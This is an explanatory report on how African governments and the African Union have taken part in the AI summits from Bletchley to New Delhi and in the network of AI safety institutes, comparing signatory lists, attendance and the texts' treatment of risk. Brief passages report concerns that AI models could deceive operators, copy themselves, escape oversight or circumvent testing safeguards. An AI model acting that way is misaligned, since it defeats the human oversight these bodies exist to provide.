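# African governments in the AI safety summits and the international network of AI safety institutes

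## The summits, the safety institutes and the African Union

Since November 2023, governments have met at a series of international summits on artificial intelligence, and several have set up public bodies that test the most advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. Those bodies formed an international network in November 2024. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda attended the first summit, and Kenya has been the network's only African member since it formed. African governments have mostly taken part as individual states, and seldom as a bloc or through the African Union (AU), which has 55 member states.

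### Frontier AI and the first summit

Britain called the first summit to discuss what it termed "frontier AI". *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction to the event, defined the term as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Unlike a narrow system, which does one job, a general-purpose model can write, program and answer questions about biology. The definition depends on the most advanced models of the day, so a frontier model of 2023 is well behind the frontier in 2026.

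This definition drew criticism at the time. Four AI companies had adopted a narrower version in July 2023, covering only models more capable than any in existence. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called it "an undefinable moving-target term" that left existing models outside regulation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. The British wording avoids part of this objection because it includes the best current models, but it still generally excludes older or cheaper systems used in a clinic or a benefits office.

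The British government was reacting to the speed of progress after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, which Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, called "a Sputnik moment for humanity". Officials singled out the dangers of misuse, such as a model helping someone carry out a biological attack or a cyberattack, and loss of control, in which an advanced system stops acting in line with human intentions. The governments at the summit accepted both concerns in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and said the risks are hard to predict because nobody fully understands what these models can do.

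Both dangers are model risks, which come from what a model can do, wherever someone runs it. Deployment risks arise when people use an AI system in a particular place. For example, a chatbot may give bad medical advice in a local language, or a welfare agency's software may cut off people who qualify for help. A UK government discussion paper for the summit covered social harms alongside misuse and loss of control, but the British organisers left misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation largely to other international processes and to each country's domestic policy. The summit therefore gave little attention to many of the most immediate harms for countries that import their AI systems and build no frontier models.

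The declaration was somewhat broader than the organisers' plan. Governments also mentioned privacy, fairness and the digital divide, and they welcomed policies to help developing countries build AI capacity. But the programme of work they agreed on dealt with frontier risk.

### From "safety" to "action" to "impact"

Four summits have taken place and hosts have come forward for two more.

| Date | Place and host | Official name | Main text for governments |
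|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park; United Kingdom | AI Safety Summit | Bletchley Declaration |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul and online; South Korea and United Kingdom | AI Seoul Summit | Seoul Declaration (leaders); Seoul Ministerial Statement (ministers) |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris; France, with India as co-chair | AI Action Summit | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI for People and the Planet |
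| February 2026 | New Delhi; India | India AI Impact Summit | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact |
| 21–22 June 2027 | Geneva; Switzerland | Geneva AI Summit | None yet |
| 2028 | United Arab Emirates | Not yet known | None yet |

All the texts that governments have agreed are voluntary. No court can enforce them, and a government that ignores one faces at most embarrassment.

The organisers of the Bletchley summit wanted "a small number of countries" and about 100 participants. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union (EU) endorsed the declaration, according to the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023). The same document announced a "mini virtual summit" with South Korea and a full meeting in France.

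The Korean event grew beyond that plan. Leaders met online on 21 May, and ministers held a separate session the next day. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), ten countries and the EU backed the leaders' declaration, while 27 countries and the EU backed the ministers' statement. The three African governments from Bletchley backed only the ministers' statement.

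The Seoul summit had already dropped "safety" from its name, and the title of its leaders' text, the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), listed safety alongside two other aims. Paris used "action" in its name instead, and New Delhi used "impact". Some policymakers at New Delhi told the journalist Beatrice Nolan that the event followed naturally from Paris, where priorities had begun to shift from governance to commerce. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 88 countries and international organisations adopted a declaration about wider access to AI and its use in health care and education. Companies made voluntary commitments to publish aggregated data on how people use their systems and to strengthen testing in under-represented languages and cultures. The testing commitment concerns deployment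 risk, which Bletchley had largely set aside. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, complained that delegates had talked in the corridors about loss of control and threats to national security, but that none of this reached the official outcome.

The summits therefore focused less on their original subject as more governments joined. The 88 signatures at New Delhi are weak evidence that three times as many governments now share the concerns raised at Bletchley, because they were given to a different kind of text.

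The Geneva summit may bring back some of the earlier concern with safety. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and pairs prosperity with "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". Switzerland announced at the New Delhi summit that it would host in 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host after it (Swissinfo, 2026).

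### What an AI safety institute does

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain launched the first at Bletchley and now calls it the AI Security Institute. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count similar organisations in ten other countries, including France and Japan.

An institute's main work is evaluating AI models, ideally with access before the company releases them. Staff test whether a model would give real help to someone planning a cyberattack or making a weapon, and whether its safeguards hold when a determined user tries to break them. They also look for signs that it could deceive its operators or copy itself without permission, and for social harms such as bias and manipulation. An institute also does research and shares its findings with other governments, companies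 and the public. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) argues for doing this work inside the state because most tests of the leading models took place inside the companies that made them, where outsiders could not check the results, and because tests that bear on national security need secret knowledge that only governments hold.

The British institute is not a regulator. It does not certify models as safe and has no say over whether companies release them.

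It also has no legal right to see the models. Companies usually keep their most capable systems on their own computers, so an outside tester can work on an unreleased model only if the developer gives it access. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic, the American makers of GPT and Claude, to keep new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. An official explained the policy by saying "Because they're American companies", according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. The White House then dropped the request, The Straits Times reported in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days.

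A month later, the British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation "does not guarantee access to new models before release". It listed the lack of statutory powers among ten gaps in British policy. The United States also has a voluntary scheme, at least for testing models' hacking abilities, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*.

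Bloomberg describes Britain's institute as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. If even that institute can lose access at another government's request, one with a small budget and no frontier developer at home has very little to bargain with. With enough computing power, a smaller institute can still test open-weight models, whose files the developer publishes for download, and Chinese companies are releasing more and more of these. It can also rely on results that better-placed governments choose to share.

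On the second day at Bletchley, leaders at a smaller session on model testing said they planned to share results with other countries in which companies would deploy a model, "where sharing can be done safely, securely and appropriately". They also said they would look to support testing capacity in developing countries. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and a group of AI companies as participants. No African government was among them, although three were at the summit.

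Six months later, the same ten countries and the EU met again and set out an ambition to build "an international network among key partners" in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). This led to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. The idea of the network went through two meetings of a group that included no African state, although Kenya is a member of the network. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety" here as well. In July 2026 UK AISI, the British institute, reported that the network had met in Seoul to continue work on good practice in testing.

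### The African Union and its Commission

The AU is based in Addis Ababa. Its highest body is the Assembly, where the heads of state and government of the 55 members make decisions together. The AU Commission is the secretariat, which prepares and carries out those decisions and represents the AU from day to day. The Commission can attend a meeting or sign a text in its own name.

When Nigeria signs a summit text, the Nigerian government makes a political commitment and no other African state does. When the African Union Commission signs, the AU's secretariat gives its support. That is useful evidence of what officials in Addis Ababa think, but it does not show that 55 governments read the text, debated it or agreed with it, and it is not grounds for counting them as signatories. For a collective position, African states have to agree on a line together and give someone a mandate to present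 it, as they have done on other subjects. On reform of the United Nations Security Council, they have had an agreed position since 2005, the Ezulwini Consensus, and a committee of ten heads of state to promote it. The AU's Continental AI Strategy, adopted in July 2024, is a shared policy framework, which is different from having a negotiator at a summit.

The AU's signature on a summit declaration lacks the body of shared law that backs the EU's. The EU endorsed the Bletchley Declaration alongside six of its member states, under a note that "countries" could include international organisations acting within their legislative or executive powers. It can pass AI laws that bind its members. The AU has no equivalent power, and its treaties bind only the states that ratify them.

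### Five forms of participation

"Taking part" in these summits can mean being invited, attending, signing, belonging to the network or speaking for the continent, and each leaves a different kind of evidence.

Because the host decides whom to invite, invitations reflect the host's priorities as much as the guest's. If a government was not invited, its absence does not show a lack of interest. Attendance shows that a government thought the meeting worth joining, in person or by video, and the rank of its representative gives some idea of how important it considered the meeting. Neither shows whether the representative influenced anything.

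Signing means that a government or body appears on the list of those agreeing to a text. Signatories have often attended the summit, but New Zealand was not represented at Bletchley and joined the declaration on 23 October 2024, almost a year later. The number of signatories can also differ from the number of countries attending. The Philippine News Agency, in *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI*, reported that 19 countries were represented at Seoul, while Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, in *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), published a text in the name of ministers from 27. Some may have joined remotely, or the agency may have counted differently.

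A government can sign every summit declaration without joining the network. Members have to keep meeting and doing technical work between summits, so they need staff who can do that work.

Speaking for the continent is the rarest of the five and the easiest to claim by accident. A president who talks about "Africa" at a summit represents only one country unless other African governments have agreed to the message and asked that president to deliver it. The same condition applies to Kenya in the international network of AI safety institutes.

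## Which African governments signed the summit texts

Kenya and Rwanda are the only African countries listed as signatories for all four summits. Nigeria signed the first three texts but not the New Delhi declaration. Another 13 African countries appear on one or two lists, although Côte d'Ivoire and South Africa each appear on only one of two conflicting versions of the Paris list. The other 38 of Africa's 54 United Nations (UN) members have signed none of the texts.

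| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rwanda | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nigeria | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Morocco | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Senegal | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Egypt | No | No | 61-country list only | Yes |
| Djibouti | No | No | Yes | No |
| Côte d'Ivoire | No | No | 61-country list only | No |
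| South Africa | No | No | 58-country list only | No |
| Botswana, Ethiopia, Gambia, Mauritius, Mozambique, Seychelles, Tanzania | No | No | No | Yes |
| African Union Commission | No | No | Yes | No |
| **African countries among all countries** | 3 of 28 (10.7%) | 3 of 27 (11.1%) | 7 of 58 (12.1%) or 8 of 61 (13.1%) | 12 of 90 (13.3%) |
| **The same, leaving out EU members** | 3 of 22 (13.6%) | 3 of 22 (13.6%) | 7 of 31 (22.6%) or 8 of 34 (23.5%) | 12 of 63 (19.0%) |

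The Bletchley and Seoul entries come from copies published by the UK government and Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, and the New Delhi entries come from a list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026). The totals count only countries, not the EU or other organisations. They also exclude New Zealand, which joined the Bletchley Declaration late. Including it would make the Bletchley figure 3 of 29.

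### What being on a list involves

The hosts used different words for agreement. The list under the Bletchley Declaration is headed "The countries represented were", and the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that the countries attending "agreed to" the declaration on 1 November, the first of the two days. The Seoul text names the countries in its opening sentence ("We, the Ministers of ..."). France listed "signatory countries", and India listed "endorsing" countries. In each case, the governments listed had allowed the host to add their names to a voluntary text.

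Governments did much of this work before they met. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that the Council, where the member states' governments decide together, opened a written vote on the Paris statement on 5 February and extended it twice. Every delegation had voted in favour by the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened. The Council filed the statement as a non-binding instrument. Delegations that arrived in Paris on 10 February therefore probably had little left to negotiate.

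The EU's paperwork is unusually informative. By contrast, Djibouti's name on a list of signatories does not show whether its cabinet debated the text or one official approved it that morning, whether it asked for any changes to the wording, or whether it has acted on the text since.

A missing name is even harder to interpret. Neither Britain nor the United States is on the Paris list. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters that a spokesperson for Britain's prime minister said the country would "only ever sign up to initiatives that are in the UK's national interest", and that the US government gave no immediate reason. Britain's absence was clearly a decision. Nigeria's absence from the New Delhi list might also have been a decision, but it could just as well have come from a missed deadline or from having nobody there with authority to agree, and the list alone doesn't show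 which.

### Seoul's two levels

At the Seoul summit, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed only at the ministerial level. The ten countries that signed the leaders' texts were the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), Australia, Singapore and South Korea.

The levels differed mainly in the cooperation each group planned. The leaders' Statement of Intent, published by the UK government, listed steps they might take together, such as sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, tracking incidents and building tests jointly.

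The ministers made a looser plan to share good practice and test data through "our AI safety institutes or other relevant institutions", wording that included countries with no institute. They also recognised that testing methods should account for cultural and linguistic diversity, a point missing from the leaders' Statement of Intent. African ministers had an obvious interest in this point, but so did India, Indonesia and many others, and the published text does not identify who proposed it.

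Seventeen of the 27 countries in the ministers' statement were outside the leaders' group, including India, Israel, Spain and Switzerland, so the group had not singled out Africa. Countries outside it could still join the network that the leaders had planned, as Kenya later did.

### Three versions of the Paris list

The French organisers left a confusing record. The Élysée, the French president's office, issued an English text of the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), dated 11 February 2025, the last day of the summit. Its numbered list has 58 entries for states, but Estonia appears twice, so there are 57 states. It also lists 15 organisations, including the UN, the AU Commission, the AI company Hugging Face and a European consumer group.

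The Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), the French version, has the same date. It lists 58 countries, omitting the second entry for Estonia and adding Cambodia, and the only organisations it keeps are the EU and the AU Commission. The copy from the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists the same countries. In all three documents, the African signatories are Djibouti, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa.

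Iceland's government published a longer list with 61 countries. It includes Côte d'Ivoire and Egypt, but not South Africa. (Since those changes would bring the total only to 59, the list must also have gained two countries from outside Africa.)

The longer list is probably the later one, which would make Côte d'Ivoire and Egypt late signatories. The Élysée told Reuters that more countries might sign in the hours after the event. TechCentral.ie's *More than 60 countries sign AI declaration at Paris summit* (2025) gave the total as 61 on 14 February, and Climate Action counted 63 signatories (61 countries, the EU and the AU Commission).

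However, late signing cannot explain why a country would disappear from the list. South Africa may have withdrawn, the French organisers may have listed it too early, or somebody may have left it out by mistake while updating the document. Estonia is listed twice, which shows that staff were making clerical errors that day. No version includes an explanation of the changes.

Djibouti, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda and Senegal appear on every version of the Paris signatory list, so these six certainly signed. The AU Commission is also on every version. Côte d'Ivoire and Egypt probably signed too. It is unclear whether South Africa signed, and anyone who counts it as a signatory should say which list they are using.

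### Eleven or twelve at New Delhi

India's official list has 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Twelve of the countries are African. Nolan reported a total of 88 countries and organisations as the summit closed, so four more apparently joined afterwards.

Lillian Nalwoga, writing for the African internet policy organisation CIPESA, said that only 11 African countries "out of the 92 countries that attended" had endorsed the declaration. But 92 is the number of endorsers, two of which are not countries, and the official list has 12 African names. Nalwoga may have taken the African count from an earlier version of the list and the total from a later one, or missed a country.

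The confusion between attending and endorsing matters more than the missing country. Nalwoga called the African endorsement "lukewarm" and suggested that either the Indian organisers had consulted African governments too little or the summit's agenda did not match Africa's priorities. These explanations would be more convincing if many African governments had come to New Delhi and then refused to sign. Nalwoga's own account of the senior visitors suggests otherwise. Mauritius and Seychelles sent heads of state, and Egypt, Kenya, Rwanda and Togo sent ministers. All of these countries except Togo endorsed the declaration. So did seven others that Nalwoga does not list as sending high-level visitors.

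So the low African total is probably due more to governments that never engaged with the summit than to governments that attended and disliked the text. Nalwoga's complaint about consultation could still be right, since poor consultation might be why governments stayed away.

### Africa's share of the signatures

Africa has 54 of the UN's 193 members, or 28%. (The AU has 55 because it also admits the Sahrawi Republic, which claims Western Sahara and has no UN seat.) African countries made up less than half that share of the signatories at every summit. Their number quadrupled between Bletchley and New Delhi, but the total number of signatories more than tripled, so their share rose by less than three percentage points.

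At New Delhi, 12 of the 54 African states (22%) endorsed the declaration, compared with 78 of the UN's other 139 members (56%). If African states had endorsed it at the same rate as the others, about 30 would have done so.

Part of the difference comes from the EU. Six of its member states were on the Bletchley list and five on the ministers' list at Seoul, but all 27 signed at both Paris and New Delhi, which lowered every other region's share. Excluding EU members, African countries made up about 14% of the signatories at the first two summits, 23% or 24% at Paris, and 19% at New Delhi, compared with 33% of UN members outside the EU. Their share fell slightly between Paris and New Delhi even though India had presented its summit as a meeting for the global South.

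African governments also made up a larger share of the founders of one Paris project than of the signatories. Nine countries launched a platform for "public interest AI", meant to support shared data, open tools and technical help for poorer countries. Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria made up a third of this group. Founding a project is a more definite act than accepting a general statement, but with only nine founders, one country more or less would change the African share by about 11 percentage points.

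### How the texts treat severe risks

At Bletchley, governments warned of catastrophic harm and said that developers of "unusually powerful and potentially harmful" systems have a particularly strong responsibility for safety. They also planned to develop tests and build public-sector expertise.

The ministers at Seoul were more specific. They recognised that a model could pose a severe risk if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons. They also said a model might escape human oversight by getting round its safeguards, deceiving or manipulating people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. They planned to identify thresholds, the points at which a risk would become severe without precautions, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

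This is the most detailed treatment of model risk in any of the four texts, and Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all signed it. Some of its commitments required little of them. For instance, the ministers recognised their role in promoting outside evaluation of frontier models "developed in our jurisdictions", and none of the three countries had a company building such models. But the ministers also accepted a role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models available in their countries, which applies to these three countries as much as to the UK.

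The Paris statement contains no thresholds. Governments commended the two earlier summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep working on transparency and on "the risks of AI to information integrity". They did not mention weapons or loss of control. Most of the statement is about access, jobs, energy and competition.

The lapse of the threshold plan suggests that signing a summit text is a weak commitment. Ministers from 27 countries signed the plan, and nine months later most of those countries signed a new statement that didn't mention it.

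The Paris statement gave African institutions more recognition than the earlier summit texts. Its signatories acknowledged the AU's Continental AI Strategy alongside the work of the EU and the G7, and looked forward to an AI summit in Kigali, Rwanda. Neither the Bletchley Declaration nor the Seoul ministers' statement refers to any African policy or event.

The New Delhi declaration no longer mentions severe risks, and the words "risk", "harm" and "safety" do not appear in it. The closest passage is a paragraph on "Secure and Trusted AI", in which governments recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and technical solutions. Much of the rest takes note of voluntary projects, such as a charter on wider access to AI and a guide to training workers. A government could endorse the declaration without any view on whether advanced AI is dangerous.

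### Whether weaker texts attracted more African governments

African signatures rose from three to 12 as the severe risks disappeared from the texts. The two changes may be connected, since a government with no frontier developer and a shortage of computing power has good reason to prefer a text about access and skills to one about models that deceive their operators.

The evidence for this is mixed. The ministers' statement at Seoul described severe risks in more detail than the Bletchley declaration had, so the texts did not weaken steadily. If such language put African governments off, some would probably have dropped out at Seoul. All three African countries on the Bletchley list were also on the ministers' list at Seoul, although Brazil, China and Ireland had been on the first and were missing from the second.

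Paris fits the idea better. The text became much weaker, the number of African signatories more than doubled, and their share of all signatories rose even when EU members are excluded. New Delhi then had the weakest text of all, but the African share of non-EU signatories fell. Nigeria, which had accepted the language on biological weapons and loss of control at Seoul, did not sign the New Delhi declaration, which mentions neither. Britain and the United States refused the Paris statement but endorsed the New Delhi one. Governments evidently consider more than how much a text has to do with severe risk.

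The larger difficulty is that the hosts changed the guest list and the text at the same time. Britain wanted a small summit, while France gathered participants from more than 100 countries. Only three African governments attended Bletchley, and all three signed. Nobody knows how many others would have accepted the declaration if Britain had invited them. A fair test would need a text with strong language on severe risks, open to any government that wanted to join.

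### The leaders' call of September 2026

A similar test came on 21 September 2026, outside the summit series, as leaders gathered for the UN's annual meetings. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), leaders and foreign ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission warned that AI systems had recently been "circumventing testing safeguards" and breaking into real-world systems. They wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, support verification and bring states together when a model crossed a capability threshold.

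Presidents William Ruto of Kenya and Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa both signed the call. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, described the leaders as urging "binding" safety measures. The call is not binding, but its demands go well beyond anything in the four summit texts.

Two of the 20 governments that signed were African (10%), very close to the share at Bletchley. Without EU members, the share was 2 of 12 (17%), a little below New Delhi's. The strongest text therefore had roughly the same African share of signatories as the weakest. A single extra signature would noticeably change these percentages, and the signatories had left the call open to others. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later. Another government may have joined by then,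 or the count may have included Finland twice, since both its president and its prime minister signed.

The call also suggests that the contrast between "safety" and "development" texts is too simple. The leaders asked for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries" in access to AI's benefits, and for scientific capacity and trusted evaluation in every region. A Kenyan or South African president could support control of frontier models and ask for a share of the expertise in the same document.

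Ramaphosa's signature also makes it less likely that South Africa left the Paris list because it objected to international statements on AI safety in general. But the two documents are 19 months apart, and the later one cannot show what happened in February 2025.

### The Paris Call

France returned to the subject of safety with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. This text is separate from the 2025 summit statement, which has a similar name, and the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) uses a third name. Six governments signed on the day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. No African government did, and neither did the AU Commission. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) also lists 14 organisations, none of them African: ten companies, including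 Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and four civil society bodies.

The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with attention to subjects that had dropped out of the summit texts: cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a shared public repository, which could help governments with few testers of their own, whether or not they had signed.

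The call's signatories recognised that the international network of AI safety institutes could make testing methods and results "more comparable and accessible to countries across different regions". Kenya belongs to that network and had signed the September call, but it was not among the first signatories in Paris.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the companies had promised shutdown mechanisms, but that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought the text was too weak to achieve much. The official copies of the call differ slightly. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories want quick results on transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The Canadian copy omits "verification" from that sentence.

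The absence of African governments from such a short list means little. Six UN members drawn at random would include no African country about one time in seven. Governments do not sign at random, but only five of the 20 September signatories signed in Paris. Kenya and South Africa did not sign, and neither did Australia, Germany, Singapore or Spain. The Canadian government's page describes the statement as open to new endorsements, so African governments may still join.

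## Who attended, at what rank and in what role

African governments have mostly sent technology ministers to the summits. It is harder to establish which governments attended than which signed the summit statements. Britain published lists of the governments taking part at Bletchley and Seoul. For Paris, the evidence comes from press reports and the delegations. India named the leaders expected in New Delhi but gave only a rough total for ministers. The table therefore probably omits some African governments that attended the last two summits.

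| Summit | African governments on record as present | Representatives named | AU Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda | Bosun Tijani (Nigeria), Paula Ingabire (Rwanda) | Not on the list |
| Seoul, 2024 | Rwanda | None | Not on the list |
| Paris, 2025 | Kenya, Morocco, Togo | William Kabogo and Philip Thigo (Kenya), Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni (Morocco) | Amani Abou-Zeid |
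| New Delhi, 2026 | Egypt, Kenya, Mauritius, Rwanda, Seychelles, Togo | Navinchandra Ramgoolam (Mauritius), Sebastien Pillay (Seychelles), Philip Thigo (Kenya) | Unclear |

### Bletchley

Matt Clifford, one of the summit's planners, wanted the roughly 100 places shared between cabinet ministers, heads of AI companies, academics and civil society, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). That left about one place for each government. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were among those invited, although Kenya and Nigeria had no national AI strategy at the time (Quenum, 2023, *Nigeria, Kenya, and Rwanda sign global declaration on AI risks and opportunities*).

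The UK government published its list of "confirmed attendees" the day before the summit, so the list shows who was expected. It includes New Zealand, which did not attend, and omits Chile, which the declaration lists as represented. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda appear in both documents, so all three almost certainly took part.

Tijani, Nigeria's minister for the digital economy, gave a speech. Condia's *Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda to ensure AI safety with ‘The Bletchley Declaration’* quotes Tijani calling AI a "historical opportunity" for development that still needed to be safe, ethical and inclusive. It also includes a photograph of him at the summit with Ingabire, Rwanda's technology minister.

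It is unclear who represented Kenya. The obvious candidate is Eliud Owalo, then the technology minister, because the British government quoted him in a press release on the first day of the summit, but the quotation is poor evidence that he attended. *UK unites with global partners to accelerate development using AI* (2023) quotes nine people, including executives at Google and Microsoft, without placing any of them at Bletchley, and press offices usually collect such quotations in advance.

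The release announced £80 million for AI projects, beginning in Africa, of which Britain would pay £38 million. Nigeria was to get help with research training and local datasets, and Kenya with expanding its AI projects. One aim was to make at least five African countries "globally influential in the worldwide conversation on AI". Tijani, Ingabire and Owalo welcomed the money, and Ingabire said it would help Africans become producers of AI and not only consumers. The three governments were therefore also at Bletchley as prospective partners in a British aid programme, which gave them a reason to come that had little to do with frontier risk.

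The British list has seven multilateral organisations, including the European Commission, the Council of Europe and the UN, but not the AU Commission. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, an AU body that monitors the continent's human rights charter, is listed under "Academia and civil society". It has no mandate to negotiate on AI for African governments. The list does not show whether Britain invited the AU Commission.

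Attending gave the three governments a chance to speak, but there is no public record of whether they changed anyone's mind. Scully (2023), a junior technology minister, told the British parliament in *Update on the AI Safety Summit* that participants had "expressed a range of views as to which risks should be prioritised", without attributing any view to a particular country.

### Seoul

*The AI Seoul Summit*, by the American think tank CSIS, says that Korea and Britain reused the Bletchley invitation list, so Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were probably all invited. None of the three attended the leaders' online session on 21 May 2024, judging by the account from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

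Rwanda seems to be the only African government that attended the ministers' session the next day. It is the only African government among the 20 in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), a participant list last updated three weeks after the event, and the only one named in The Asia Business Daily's report of the session, *The Government Will Step Up to Ensure AI Safety and Sustainability*. Neither source identifies Rwanda's representative. The multilateral bodies on the UK list are the European Commission, the OECD and the UN, so the AU was missing again.

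Yet the ministers of Kenya and Nigeria signed a statement that was, according to the copy from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, "based on the discussion" at that session. Chile, Indonesia, Israel, Mexico, the Netherlands and New Zealand also signed without appearing on the participant list, while China took part but did not sign. Some of the eight may have followed by video or sent embassy staff whom the organisers did not count, but of the three African signatories, only Rwanda can be shown to have been in the room.

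No summit in this series took place in Kenya, although *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) includes a 2024 summit there among those that followed Bletchley, along with South Korea and France. In a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues), the British minister Kanishka Narayan lists Bletchley, Seoul and Paris as the meetings before New Delhi, and the Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report* counts New Delhi as the fourth. The mistake may have come from an African consultation on the responsible use of AI by armed forces, which Kenya hosted as part of a separate diplomatic process on military AI. Segun and colleagues also mention this consultation, citing a Kenyan defence ministry notice from June 2024.

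### Paris

African governments were more visible in Paris. Kabogo, the technology minister, and Thigo, the special envoy on technology, led Kenya's delegation, according to TechTrendsKE's *CS Kabogo, Amb. Thigo Lead Kenyan Delegation as France AI Summit Begins*. Fornet Maroc's *Morocco joins AI Action Summit* reported that Seghrouchni, the minister responsible for digital transition, led Morocco's delegation. Togo's digital ministry co-hosted an event on AI for development with France's development agency and the Paris Peace Forum (2025), a French organisation that works on international cooperation. Togo did not sign the summit statement, so the signature list understates African attendance.

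TechTrendsKE reported that Kenya, Mauritania, Senegal, South Africa and Togo sat on working groups and steering committees during preparations for the Paris summit. The summit statement was probably almost final before the opening, so governments had a better chance of changing it through these groups than by attending the summit itself. Mauritania and Togo took part in the preparations but did not sign the statement.

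The AU Commission also sent Abou-Zeid, its commissioner for infrastructure and energy, a post roughly equivalent to a minister's. Abou-Zeid spoke about the AU's commitment to AI for development, according to the African Union's *Africa at the Forefront of AI Revolution* (2025). CAPMAD's *AI Summit 2025* (2025), a programme notice, also listed Abou-Zeid for a "fireside chat" with a senior UNESCO official on how to carry out the Continental AI Strategy. The AU described Abou-Zeid as "outgoing", so someone else would have to follow up on anything agreed in Paris.

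### The public interest AI initiative

In Paris, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria became founding members of the platform for public interest AI, which launched on 11 February 2025 as Current AI. Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) put the initial investment at $400 million. The partnership planned to share data and tools and to develop ways of auditing AI systems. It also listed linguistic diversity as a priority, which matters to countries whose languages the leading models handle badly.

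The launch document separates seven "core partners" from nine "country partners". The core group consists of the French government, Google, Salesforce and four philanthropic organisations. The three African governments are in the second group, with Chile, Finland, Germany, Slovenia, Switzerland and France, which appears in both. (The copy of the Paris statement in Digital Watch Observatory's *AI Action Summit* has India as a founding member in place of Switzerland. The three African names are the same.)

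It is uncertain how much the African members contributed. Gulf News' *11 tech bosses back launch of 'public interest' AI partnership* reported that some of the $400 million would come from governments, and named Nigeria as one of them. Current AI said more loosely that Nigeria was among eight governments that had "committed to supporting the partnership". The launch document does not give an amount for any country or explain who would decide how to spend the money. Being a founding member is therefore good evidence that a government publicly backed the project, but not that it had a say over the budget.

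The argument for African influence over the idea itself is stronger. Élysée officials told reporters that a year of conversations with African countries about their needs had inspired the initiative. If so, African governments helped shape one of the main products of the Paris summit. But the officials had an obvious interest in presenting a French project this way, and President Emmanuel Macron described its purpose differently at the launch. He began with "developing our own AI ecosystems in France and Europe" before mentioning the rest of the world. African requests for data and computing power probably gave France useful support for something it also wanted for itself.

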